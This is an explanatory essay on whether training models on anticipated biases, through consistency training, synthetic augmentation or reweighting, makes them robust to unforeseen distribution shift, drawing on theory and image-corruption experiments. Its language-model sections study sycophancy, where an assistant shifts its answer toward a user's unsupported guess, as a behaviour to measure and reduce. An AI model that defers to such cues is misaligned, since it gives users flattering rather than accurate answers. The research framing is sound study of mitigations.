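# Does training on the biases expected in production make a model robust to distribution shift?

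## The claim and how it can be tested

Machine-learning models are often used on inputs that differ systematically from their training examples, and their accuracy then tends to fall. A common proposal for making a model robust, meaning that it stays accurate despite such differences, is to predict the differences and train on examples of them.

Suppose a language model assistant answers multiple-choice questions, and its developer knows that users often add a guess, such as "I think it's B". The guess carries no valid evidence about the question, yet language models tend to shift their answers towards it, which researchers call sycophancy. To reduce this, the developer records the model's answers to several thousand questions with no guess attached, then adds a guess to each question and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased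 Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) tested this method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the family of methods that grew from it is called consistency training. The trained assistant will probably resist "I think it's B", but it is less clear what it will do when a user pastes in a faulty argument for B, or when the user's guess happens to be right.

### What shifts, and what counts as a bias

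Distribution shift is a difference between the data that shaped a model in training and the data it meets in production, that is, in use on real inputs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from hospitals, wildlife cameras, satellites and similar sources, describe it with a mixture. Each domain d (one hospital, say, or one camera) has its own distribution P_d, and the training data are the weighted sum

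P_train = Σ q_d P_d.

The production distribution is also a weighted sum of sources, but with different weights. A hospital with zero weight in training and positive weight in production is a source the model was not trained on. If the training data included every hospital and only the weights have changed, the model was trained on every source, but in different proportions.

The simplest kind of shift, called covariate shift, changes the inputs but not their correct labels. For example, an image classifier trained on sharp photographs might start to receive blurred ones, but a photograph of a dog should still be labeled "dog" when it is blurred. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) defines covariate shift as a case where p(x), the distribution of inputs, differs between training and production, while p(y|x), the rule that assigns labels to inputs, stays the same.

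Group proportions can also change. A filter for abusive comments may be trained on very few comments about a religious minority and receive many after release. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training examples, so a model can do badly on a small group while barely raising that average.

The kind of shift that matters most for what follows involves a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in production. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing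 when the objects appeared elsewhere. It had learned to use location, the shortcut, when the experimenters had intended it to use shape, the core feature. A core feature is the part of the input that properly determines the answer. Classifying by location and classifying by shape both fitted every training example, so the training data gave no basis for preferring either rule, and a test set with the same layout could not have exposed the difference.

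Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put this into a formula. They treat an input x as a core feature plus some attribute a, such as the background of a photograph, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label as

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The shortcut enters through the middle factor. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, like much of this literature, uses the example of cows and camels, and invented numbers can show the size of the effect. Suppose a hazy silhouette could equally well be either animal, the two are equally common, and in the training photographs 90% of such cows and 10% of such camels stand on grass. The first factor is then 1 and P(cow) is 0.5. Grass makes the middle factor 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so on its training data the model should give a silhouette on grass a 0.9 probability of being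 a cow. If both animals stand on grass equally often in production, the middle factor is 1 and the grass should not affect the answer. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) calls this kind of change correlation shift. The labels keep their shares, and inputs with a given label and attribute look the same as before, but the frequency of the attribute within each label changes. This can also be seen as a change in the proportions of groups such as "cow on grass" and "cow on sand".

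*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) calls a shift in-support if every production input could reasonably have appeared in the training data, and out-of-support if some could not. For example, a shift from cats mostly indoors to cats mostly outdoors is in-support, while night photographs are out-of-support for a model that has only seen daylight.

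In discussions of targeted training, which means training on examples of a shift expected in production, "bias" can mean two different things. One is a shifted input, such as a photograph with blur or fog. The other is a misleading cue, where a cue is any feature of an input that can affect the answer but should not. For language model prompts, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) defines bias more narrowly as text that points to one answer option without giving valid evidence for it. Shifted inputs and misleading cues pose different problems. A model can disregard a cue such as a user's guess and still have the full question, but blur damages the core feature itself, which the model still has to read.

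### Three ways of supplying the examples

The most direct way to train on the biases expected in production is to collect inputs from production and label them. If the new examples come from the distribution the model will face, ordinary learning theory applies and no special method is needed. For comparison, Koh and colleagues replace part of the training set with examples from the target distribution on several of their datasets, keeping the total size about the same, and find that the resulting models do well on both distributions. The drawbacks are the cost of labeling and the need to wait until the inputs exist. The collection need not always be large. In one experiment by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 64 carefully balanced portraits made a pre-trained model more robust than a standard dataset of over 160,000 did.

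Developers can also synthesise the examples. They blur the photographs they already have, or paste a guess into an existing question. This is cheap, and the label comes free, because the change should not alter the right answer. The condition in *Position* (2026) expresses the aim compactly:

f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x,

where f is the model and g the change to the input. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, point out a further saving. If the model already answers well without the cue, its own answer can serve as the training target, so nobody has to write model answers that may later go out of date. What can go wrong is the imitation. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat synthetic examples as draws from an approximate model of how the world produces data, and the benefit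 depends on how good the approximation is. It can be good enough: Koh and colleagues cite a finding that training with artificial blur improved accuracy on real blurry photographs.

The remaining way needs no new data. A developer who already has a few examples of the unusual case can give them more weight in training. Wiles and colleagues give the weight as p / p_train, the desired frequency of a combination of attributes divided by its frequency in the training set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) includes a widely used test set, Waterbirds, to which this weighting can be applied. It consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly the matching one. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so making all four combinations equally common would mean drawing each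 of those 56 about 21 times as often. The mistakes of a model that relies on the background, previously too rare to matter, would then have a large effect on training. But the ratio is undefined when p_train is zero. Reweighting a collection of daytime photographs can't add night ones, so this method is limited to in-support shifts.

All three methods make the training data more like what the developer expects in production. They can reduce a model's reliance on a cue only if the cue does not help predict the right answer in the added examples. None of them directly teaches the model a general concept of irrelevance, so the model may learn one or may learn only to ignore a list of specific cues.

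### Three claims

"Training on the expected biases makes the model robust" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. The model becomes robust to the anticipated bias, the one the developer put into the training data.
2. The model becomes robust to held-out biases, which the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing.
3. The model loses nothing elsewhere, and in particular does as well as before on ordinary inputs.

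The claim about held-out biases matters most in practice because, as Chua and colleagues explain, it is difficult to predict which biases a model will encounter after deployment. A held-out bias stands in for one of these unpredicted biases.

### The test

To separate the claims, an experimenter needs to score two models, one with targeted training and one without, on ordinary inputs, the anticipated bias and at least one held-out bias. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent. Its last three rows are alternative results the same experiment might produce.

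| Model | Ordinary inputs | Anticipated bias | Held-out bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90 | 60 | 58 |
| Control: equal further training on unbiased examples | 90 | 64 | 64 |
| Targeted training, if it gives general robustness | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Targeted training, if it overfits to the anticipated bias | 90 | 87 | 64 |
| Targeted training, if it does harm elsewhere | 82 | 87 | 50 |

A generally robust model improves on both the anticipated bias and the held-out bias, with no loss on ordinary inputs. The overfitted model scores slightly higher on the anticipated bias (87 against 85) and the same on ordinary inputs, so a developer who saw only those two columns would pick it. But it does no better than the control on the held-out bias. In the last row, training has made the model more resistant to the anticipated bias but less accurate on ordinary inputs. That model also does worse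 than the starting model on the held-out bias, which could happen if it stopped using one shortcut and relied more on another.

Real results mostly fall between general robustness and overfitting, so it helps to measure how much of the gain carries over to the held-out bias. Compared with the control, the generally robust model gains 21 points on the anticipated bias and 16 on the held-out one, so about three quarters of its gain transfers, while none of the overfitted model's gain does.

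Many studies leave out the control row, which matters because extra training can change a model's behaviour whatever the examples contain. Compared with the starting model, the overfitted model seems to have gained 6 points on the held-out bias, but the control gains the same 6 points without having seen any biased examples. Chua and colleagues ran such a control. They trained a second copy of GPT-3.5 on prompts without cues, paired with its own answers, and matched the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and the mix of answer formats. That alone made the model follow users' suggestions about 28% less. Gupta and colleagues include the same control in their comparison of four consistency-training methods. The effect may be smaller with images. *Control+Shift* (2024) found that more data from the training distribution did not by itself make classifiers more robust,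 though earlier work had found otherwise. Because the effect varies, each study has to measure it.

Scores are comparable down a column but much less so along a row. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder for any model to detect, so a low score there may reflect a harder task as much as a shift. Similarly, a low score on a held-out bias may reflect that the bias is stronger than the anticipated one.

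Some cells need a measure other than plain accuracy. For a shortcut, the usual one is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test examples are grouped by label and shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Yang and colleagues show that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as worst-case precision. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's excellent worst-group score fell by about 34.7% or 34.7 percentage points (the wording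 allows either) when the make-up of the minority group changed. Worst-group accuracy on the listed groups therefore belongs in the column for the anticipated bias.

Chua and colleagues measure the effect of cues in prompts with the biased reasoning rate, which is how often the model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it, minus how often it picks that answer without a cue. If a model chooses wrong option B on 10% of questions without a cue and on 35% when the user suggests B, the rate is 25 percentage points. A lower rate is better. The subtraction avoids counting mistakes the model would make anyway as sycophancy.

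This rate, like most tests of consistency training, counts only wrong cues, so an assistant that ignored its users altogether would get a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measure what happens when the suggested answer is correct, which tests part of the claim that nothing is lost elsewhere. A model also needs some predictors that are unreliable on their own. *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He, 2022) contrasts the film title in "Titanic is great", which a sentiment classifier should ignore, with the negation in "I don't like the movie". Negation alone does not determine a sentence's sentiment, but a model that ignores it will misread many sentences.

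A good score on a held-out bias is stronger evidence of robustness the more that bias differs from the trained one. If a model was trained on "I think it's B", a new paraphrase of that cue is hardly held out at all. Gupta and colleagues test a small change, moving the same cue from before the answer options to after them, and a larger one, using other types of cue such as a distracting fact. Even these other types are biases that researchers had already noticed and knew how to write down. Success on them therefore supports robustness only to broadly similar biases, though failure would be strong evidence against general robustness.

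## What theory guarantees and what it does not

Theory supports targeted training most strongly when the developer knows in advance exactly how production will differ. Suppose 80% of a classifier's training photographs show daylight scenes and 20% show dusk, while production will bring equal numbers of each. The developer can then reweight the training examples, as described earlier, by

w(x) = p_production(x) / p_training(x),

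which statisticians call importance weighting. A daylight photograph gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a dusk photograph 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The table applies these weights to three classifiers with invented error rates.

| Classifier | Error in daylight | Error at dusk | Unweighted average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 17.5% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12.5% |
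| C | 5% | 15% | 7% | 10% |

The weighted average equals the error rate in production. If training can produce only A or B, ordinary training picks A, while importance weighting picks B, which is clearly better in production. If training can also produce C, both methods pick C, so the weights make no difference.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proves a general version of this for very large samples. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels, and misspecified otherwise. The ratio above is the best weight for a misspecified model, which has to make errors somewhere, while equal weights are best for a well-specified one.

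*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended the result for well-specified models to limited samples, proving that no method using the same labeled training data can beat the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. The shift can still increase the number of training examples the model needs. In the simplest linear regression (one input, no intercept), that number is multiplied by the average of x² in production divided by its average in training, so a ratio of 10 means ten times as many examples. The proof covers only methods without labels from production, so collecting such labels can still help.

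It is debatable whether modern networks count as well-specified. Ge and colleagues argue that very large models come close, because they can represent almost any relation. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that flexible models can be misspecified too. For instance, a model that can only represent smooth functions can't reproduce a sudden jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves. Without weights, a misspecified model of this kind learns the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be poor for production inputs.

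Importance weighting also assumes that the shift is an in-support covariate shift and that the developer knows the weights or can estimate them well. A change in a shortcut is not a covariate shift, because grass then no longer predicts a cow. The developer then has to weight combinations of label and shortcut, such as "cow on sand", which requires knowing the shortcut.

### Weights that stop working

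Even correct weights may have little effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

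This probably happens because these networks can fit every training example. An example's weight matters when a model can't avoid every mistake, because it affects which mistakes the model makes. A network that classifies all its training data correctly doesn't face that choice. Its parameters keep changing because its training loss never quite reaches zero, but earlier theory on linear networks showed that the boundary between the classes approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect.

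For the Waterbirds data described earlier, giving the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land 21 times the weight could therefore achieve little if the network memorises all 56. Byrd and Lipton found that weighting kept some of its effect when they stopped training early or used L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Removing examples of one class, which changes where the training examples lie, clearly affected predictions where weighting did not.

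There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, not combinations of label and shortcut, and developers often stop training long before the effect fades. For example, developers typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the data, but when Byrd and Lipton tested it with the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle.

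### A bound on production error

Instead of proposing a way to train, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put a limit on how badly a given classifier can do in production. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is

production error ≤ training error + D + λ.

Here "training error" means the error rate on the training distribution. D measures how far apart the training and production distributions are. It is the largest difference between how often two classifiers disagree in training and how often they disagree in production, over all pairs of classifiers the learning method could produce. λ is the lowest sum of training and production error that any single classifier could achieve.

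In the cows and camels example, suppose the animals are now clearly visible, and 90% of cows but only 10% of camels stand on grass in training, with these figures reversed in production. The learner can classify by the animal or by the background. These two rules disagree on 10% of training pictures and 90% of production pictures, so D is 0.8. The animal rule makes no errors in either setting, so λ is 0. For the background rule, the bound is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which is exactly its error rate in production. For the animal rule, the bound is 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, although its actual error rate is 0. The bound is this loose because it has to cover the worst rule that fits the training data, even when the learner has found the right one.

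If the pictures show only hazy silhouettes, the learner can use only the background. A rule that does well in training then does badly in production, and λ rises to 1, so the bound is useless. A developer could not detect this from unlabeled production pictures, because half of them show grass in either setting. A developer can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from production inputs and measuring its accuracy. But estimating λ requires labeled production data, and as Ben-David and colleagues remark, a developer with enough of that would have little need for the training data.

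They also analysed the case closest to targeted training, where the developer adds some labeled production examples to a large older dataset. The model minimises

α × (error on production examples) + (1 − α) × (error on older examples).

Raising α shifts weight from the large but less relevant older sample to the small but more relevant production sample. The best α depends on the size of both samples, the distance between the distributions and the complexity of the model. In an example with a linear classifier of product reviews that uses 1,600 word features, by this analysis, it is best to drop the older data entirely once there are about 3,130 labeled production examples. Ben-David and colleagues caution that their bound is too loose to predict actual error rates, but in their experiments on Amazon reviews, the α that minimised the bound also gave low error.

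This is good support for the claim about anticipated biases, provided that the examples come from production. It is much weaker support for held-out biases, because D and λ both refer to one production distribution. A new bias changes both, and the developer has no examples from which to estimate them. Training against the worst case in a chosen set of inputs extends the guarantee only to that set.

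### The examples must break the link between cue and label

Real production examples can also teach a model to rely on a cue. Suppose the developer of an assistant that answers true-or-false questions adds production logs to its training data, and the user's guess is right in 90% of them. The model can then reduce its error by following the guess, so training on the logs makes it more sycophantic. None of the guarantees above rules this out, because following the guess lowers the error on data like the logs.

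*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports a severe failure of this kind on a standard benchmark of coloured handwritten digits. The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 86.4% accuracy on the training data and 14.5% on the test, whereas a model that could use only shape reached 72.1% on the test. The training data contained thousands of digits in both colours, but these examples didn't make the model robust because colour helped predict the label in them.

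Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the lesson. If a cue agrees with the label a fraction r of the time, and the two labels are equally common, the cue multiplies the odds of the label it points to by r / (1 − r). The natural logarithm of this, the log-odds, is convenient because the log-odds of independent pieces of evidence add up:

s = ln(r / (1 − r)).

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a strength of ln 9 = 2.20. At 50% the strength is 0, and the model does best to ignore the cue. At 10% it is −2.20, so the model should lean towards the opposite answer. A cue that is always wrong has no finite strength, and training keeps pushing the model to contradict it more strongly.

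Examples in which the cue always misleads therefore don't teach a model to ignore the cue. An assistant trained only on examples where the user's guess is wrong can learn to contradict the user on true-or-false questions, or to rule out the option the user suggests on multiple-choice questions. It would have an excellent biased reasoning rate but would fail whenever a user was right. To make the guess uninformative on a question with four options, the developer has to make it right a quarter of the time.

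The effect of added examples depends on the proportions in the whole training set. Suppose the set starts with 10,000 true-or-false questions on which the user's guess is right 90% of the time. Adding 10,000 questions with random guesses lowers the overall figure to 70% and the strength from 2.20 to 0.85, which is still well above zero. Adding 8,000 questions on which the guess is always wrong instead lowers the figure to exactly 50%. Misleading examples can therefore offset an existing correlation, though those 8,000 questions on their own would teach the model to contradict the user. The offset works only if the model can't distinguish the added questions from the old ones. If they differ in style, it can learn to follow the guess in one style and reject it in the other.

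Breaking the link between a cue and the label lowers accuracy when the cue would have remained informative. On the coloured digits, a model restricted to shape was right on 75.2% of the training data, about 11 percentage points less than the model that also used colour. If colour had kept the same relationship to the label in production, ignoring it would have made the model less accurate there too.

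### Covering some shortcuts and missing others

Most data contain several shortcuts, and a developer's list will probably miss some of them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out the consequences in a simplified linear model. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs, but the main result follows from Bayes' theorem in a few lines and is easy to check.

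In Alavi's model there are two equally common labels, one core feature and any number of shortcuts. Each feature agrees with the label at its own fixed rate, above 50%, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. Targeted training covers a shortcut by replacing it with a coin toss in every training example, which reduces its strength to zero. With unlimited data, logistic regression (a linear classifier that adds up weighted features) learns exactly the log-odds given above. For an input whose core feature points to the right label, define the margin as

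margin = s_core + Σ s (uncovered shortcuts that point the right way) − Σ s (uncovered shortcuts that point the wrong way).

The model is correct if the margin is above zero and wrong otherwise. Covered shortcuts drop out completely.

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and two shortcuts agree 85% and 80% of the time. Their log-odds are 1.10, 1.73 and 1.39. The table gives the margin for each combination of reversed and covered shortcuts. A reversed shortcut points to the wrong label. The margins use unrounded log-odds, so some differ by 0.01 from sums of the rounded figures.

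| Shortcuts reversed in the input | None covered | First covered | Second covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.22 | 2.48 | 2.83 | 1.10 |
| First only | 0.75 | 2.48 | −0.64 | 1.10 |
| Second only | 1.45 | −0.29 | 2.83 | 1.10 |
| Both | −2.02 | −0.29 | −0.64 | 1.10 |

On inputs where only the second shortcut is reversed, the margin with nothing covered is 1.10 + 1.73 − 1.39 = 1.45, so the model is correct. It still relies on the second shortcut, but the core feature and the first shortcut together outweigh it. Covering the first shortcut removes its contribution and leaves 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29, so the model is wrong. Covering both shortcuts gives 1.10, and the model is correct again.

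The harm can be large. Suppose the second shortcut always points to the wrong label in production, while the first still points to the right one. The untreated model is right whenever the core feature is, which is 75% of the time. After training that covers only the first shortcut, the model is never right, even though the training used perfect examples and removed a real shortcut.

Alavi gives the exact condition for this. Covering a shortcut that points to the correct answer lowers a group's margin by the shortcut's strength, so the group goes from correct to wrong if its margin was above zero but no greater than that strength. Here the margin is 1.45 and the strength is 1.73, so the condition is met. This pattern is called the Whac-a-Mole effect because suppressing one shortcut brings up another.

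Yet Alavi also proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows. The margin is lowest on inputs where every uncovered shortcut is reversed, and covering any of those shortcuts can only raise that lowest margin. In the table, it rises from −2.02 with neither shortcut covered to −0.29 or −0.64 with one covered, and to 1.10 with both. However, the model gets one of the four groups wrong with neither shortcut covered and two wrong with either one covered. Worst-group accuracy is zero in all three cases, so a developer who tracked only that figure would not see that covering one shortcut made the model fail on more groups.

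Full coverage isn't always necessary, because the model classifies every group correctly once the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined. If the core feature in the example agreed with the label 90% of the time, its strength would be 2.20, and covering either shortcut would be enough. Covering the strongest shortcuts first minimizes the number that need to be covered. Testing shortcuts one at a time can miss them. In the "None covered" column, reversing either shortcut alone leaves the answer correct, and the answer is wrong only when both are reversed.

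In the logistic model, covering one shortcut in training does not change the weights on the others, so the model learns to ignore only the shortcuts on the developer's list. It can still be robust to an unlisted shortcut, but only if the core feature is strong enough to outweigh it.

### Edits that spoil the label

So far every edit has left the right answer unchanged. In practice, an image editor asked to replace the grass behind a cow might turn the cow into a camel, and if an automatic check misses this, the picture enters the training data with the label "cow". Such errors weaken the link between the core feature and the label. Alavi shows that all groups stay correct as long as the share of bad edits is below

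δ* = (p − q) / (2p − 1),

where p is the rate at which the core feature agrees with the label. If one shortcut is uncovered, q is its agreement rate, and if none is, q is 0.5. (With several uncovered, q is the rate that corresponds to the sum of their log-odds.) For a core feature at 90% and an uncovered shortcut at 80%, the tolerance is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5% of the edits. Covering that shortcut as well raises it to 50%. Unequal classes reduce the tolerance. If one class makes up 21% of the data, even full coverage and a nearly perfect core feature leave a tolerance of only about 21%.

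A single bad edit can make a model rely entirely on a shortcut that the other edits don't cover, such as the background. Suppose the animal and the background both match the label in every training example, except for one edited picture of a camel on grass that is mislabeled as a cow. The background still matches the label in that picture, but the animal doesn't. If the model trains until it fits every example, then under mild conditions on the other edits, it ends up relying only on the background. Adding one correctly labeled picture of a cow on sand would restore some weight to the animal.

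Alavi also offers a guarantee that applies to any network, not only the linear model. A classifier can be wrong about an edited input only if it was wrong about the original or the edit changed its prediction. Suppose it errs on 4% of ordinary inputs, accepted edits change its prediction 6% of the time, and an audit finds that at most 10% of accepted edits are invalid. Its error on valid edits is then at most 4 + 6 / 0.9, or about 10.7%, plus an allowance for sampling error. The guarantee requires that the check used to accept edits doesn't reject valid ones selectively. It covers only the types of edit tested, applied one at a time, and doesn't bound the error on inputs where a shortcut is systematically reversed.

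### Where real networks depart from the linear model

The most important difference between Alavi's linear model and a neural network concerns transfer. The linear model has a separate weight for each shortcut, so learning to ignore one cannot weaken its reliance on another. A neural network builds shared internal features, so training it to disregard a user's guess might also reduce its response to other kinds of social pressure. The lack of transfer in Alavi's model therefore follows from its linear design and is not evidence about neural networks.

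Real shortcuts are also rarely independent. Grass and open sky tend to appear in the same photographs, so a network may treat them as one shortcut, or rely on the sky when the grass becomes uninformative. The linear model is also given the core feature, whereas a network has to learn to extract it. A network that has always relied on easy shortcuts may never have learned to do this, so removing them could leave it with few useful features.

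Finally, the theorems assume perfect edits of every training example. Developers usually mix edited and unedited data, so the model still gives covered shortcuts some weight, as the arithmetic on user guesses showed. The logistic results also assume unlimited data and training to the exact optimum. In Alavi's experiments on networks, most changes in accuracy went in the predicted direction, but bad edits lowered accuracy gradually, without the sharp threshold in the theory.

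### Why training data alone cannot identify the shortcut

Lin and colleagues prove that even a better learning method cannot, in general, find the shortcuts without a developer's list if it has only inputs and labels. Their example pools data equally from two environments, such as two hospitals. In the pooled data, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another agrees 85% of the time.

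Such data could arise in at least two ways. The 75% feature might be stable, with the same agreement rate in both environments, while the other agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Alternatively, the 85% feature might be stable, while the other agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in both cases. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only the 75% feature in 11.25%, only the 85% feature in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learning method that sees only the pooled data has to treat the two cases alike, although it should rely on a different feature in each.

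Alavi quantifies the tradeoff for inputs on which the two features point to different labels, assuming the stable feature is right about them. An answer that is correct if the first feature is stable is wrong if the second is, so any classifier's accuracies in the two cases add up to 100%. A classifier that does better than chance in one case therefore does worse than chance in the other.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this by making a second version of the coloured digits in which colour was stable and shape was not. They tested EIIL, a method that tries to infer the environments from an early model's mistakes. It reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training had the opposite pattern, with 14.5% when shape was stable and 80.1% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation was given the environment of each example, so it could look for the feature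 whose relation to the label stayed the same across environments. It did reasonably well in both cases, with 66.4% when shape was stable and 84.7% when colour was.

In targeted training, the developer supplies the missing information by editing the data. Scrambling the colours while keeping the labels assumes that colour doesn't matter. If that assumption is wrong, the training removes the model's best evidence. Even if it is right, it applies only to colour. For a shortcut that nobody has listed, any preference for the core feature must come from elsewhere, such as the network's design or its earlier training on other data. Lin and colleagues attribute the successes of existing methods to built-in preferences of this kind, which suit some datasets and fail on others.

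## Experiments with distorted images

Only experiments can show whether a neural network learns to ignore variations that were absent from its training. Distorted images allow the cleanest experiments, because the researcher controls exactly which distortions the network sees in training and which appear only in the test.

### Training on one distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment of this kind that also tested people. The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers reduced its 1,000 categories to 16 everyday ones, such as dog, chair and truck, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In 82,880 laboratory trials, people saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose a category. They did about as well as three networks trained on ordinary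 photographs when the pictures were greyscale, and much better when the pictures were blurred, rotated or noisy. When the noise was strong, one network labeled almost every picture a bottle.

The researchers then trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch, each on a single distortion. These networks consistently beat people by a wide margin on the distortion they were trained on. On other distortions, they did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary colour photographs in a few cases and worse in others. The worst failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

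Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. One network trained on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight distortions they trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the one left out. A network specialised for the omitted distortion scored over 70% on it, so the broader training gave at most about an eighth of the specialised network's advantage over chance.

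Another set of networks, trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion, seemed to improve on a few distortions that were not in their training data. But these networks were trained for 200 passes through the data, while the single-distortion networks were trained for 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with 200 passes, so Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the longer training may explain most of the gain.

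Later work mostly used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's test images. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Other researchers trained several ResNet-50s on a few of these corruptions, choosing the corruption and its severity at random for each image. Some robustness transferred to other corruptions, but overall the networks were robust only to the ones they were trained on.

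The human results show that much broader robustness is possible. The participants had a lifetime of experience with rain, fog and poor light, but they had never seen many of the exact distortions in the experiment.

### Milder noise transfers further

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results with noise. They took a ResNet-50 that already performed well on ordinary photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. They left half the pictures in each batch clean. Of the noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

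They also trained the classifier on noise from a second network, the generator, which was trained at the same time to make the classifier err as often as possible. The total amount of noise was fixed, and the generator couldn't tailor it to individual pictures. In one version, the generator drew the noise for each pixel independently, and in another it could produce patterns up to three pixels across. The researchers regularly restarted the generator and mixed in noise from its earlier states so that the classifier would stay robust to it.

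The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in per cent, averaged within each family from figures rounded to whole numbers.

| Family | Starting network | Gaussian noise | Learned noise, independent pixels | Learned noise, small patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 26.7 | 58.0 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| Blur | 35.3 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| Weather | 46.3 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Digital | 45.5 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 |

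The benefit of training on Gaussian noise transferred almost completely within the noise family. Accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on Gaussian noise and from 24% to 57% on impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise. The network had never trained on impulse noise. On the 12 corruptions outside the noise family, average accuracy rose 4.8 percentage points, from 42.3% to 47.1%, which is about 15% of the 31-point gain on noise.

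The gains outside the family were also uneven. Accuracy rose by 11 points on glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, by 10 on pixelation and by 9 on JPEG compression, but by only 2 on snow. It didn't change on brightness or contrast, and it fell by 2 points on fog. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Training on learned noise made the classifier much more resistant to noise but added little on other corruptions. The median length of the Gaussian noise vector needed to cause a mistake was 39.0 for the starting network, 74.8 after Gaussian training and 136.7 after training on learned noise with independent pixels. On the 12 other corruptions, training on independent-pixel noise beat Gaussian training by only 0.6 points. Learned noise with small patterns did no better than Gaussian noise on average, though it gained 4 points on snow, which its patterns resembled.

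Rusak and colleagues point out that the noise in the 2018 experiment was far more severe than theirs. This may explain much of the disagreement, since a network that has to classify nearly unrecognisable pictures may learn to exploit the statistics of one kind of noise. Rusak and colleagues also trained differently, starting from an existing network and keeping half the pictures clean. They got worse results when they trained from scratch. The benefit of targeted training therefore depends on how the developer trains the network as well as on which biases are in the data.

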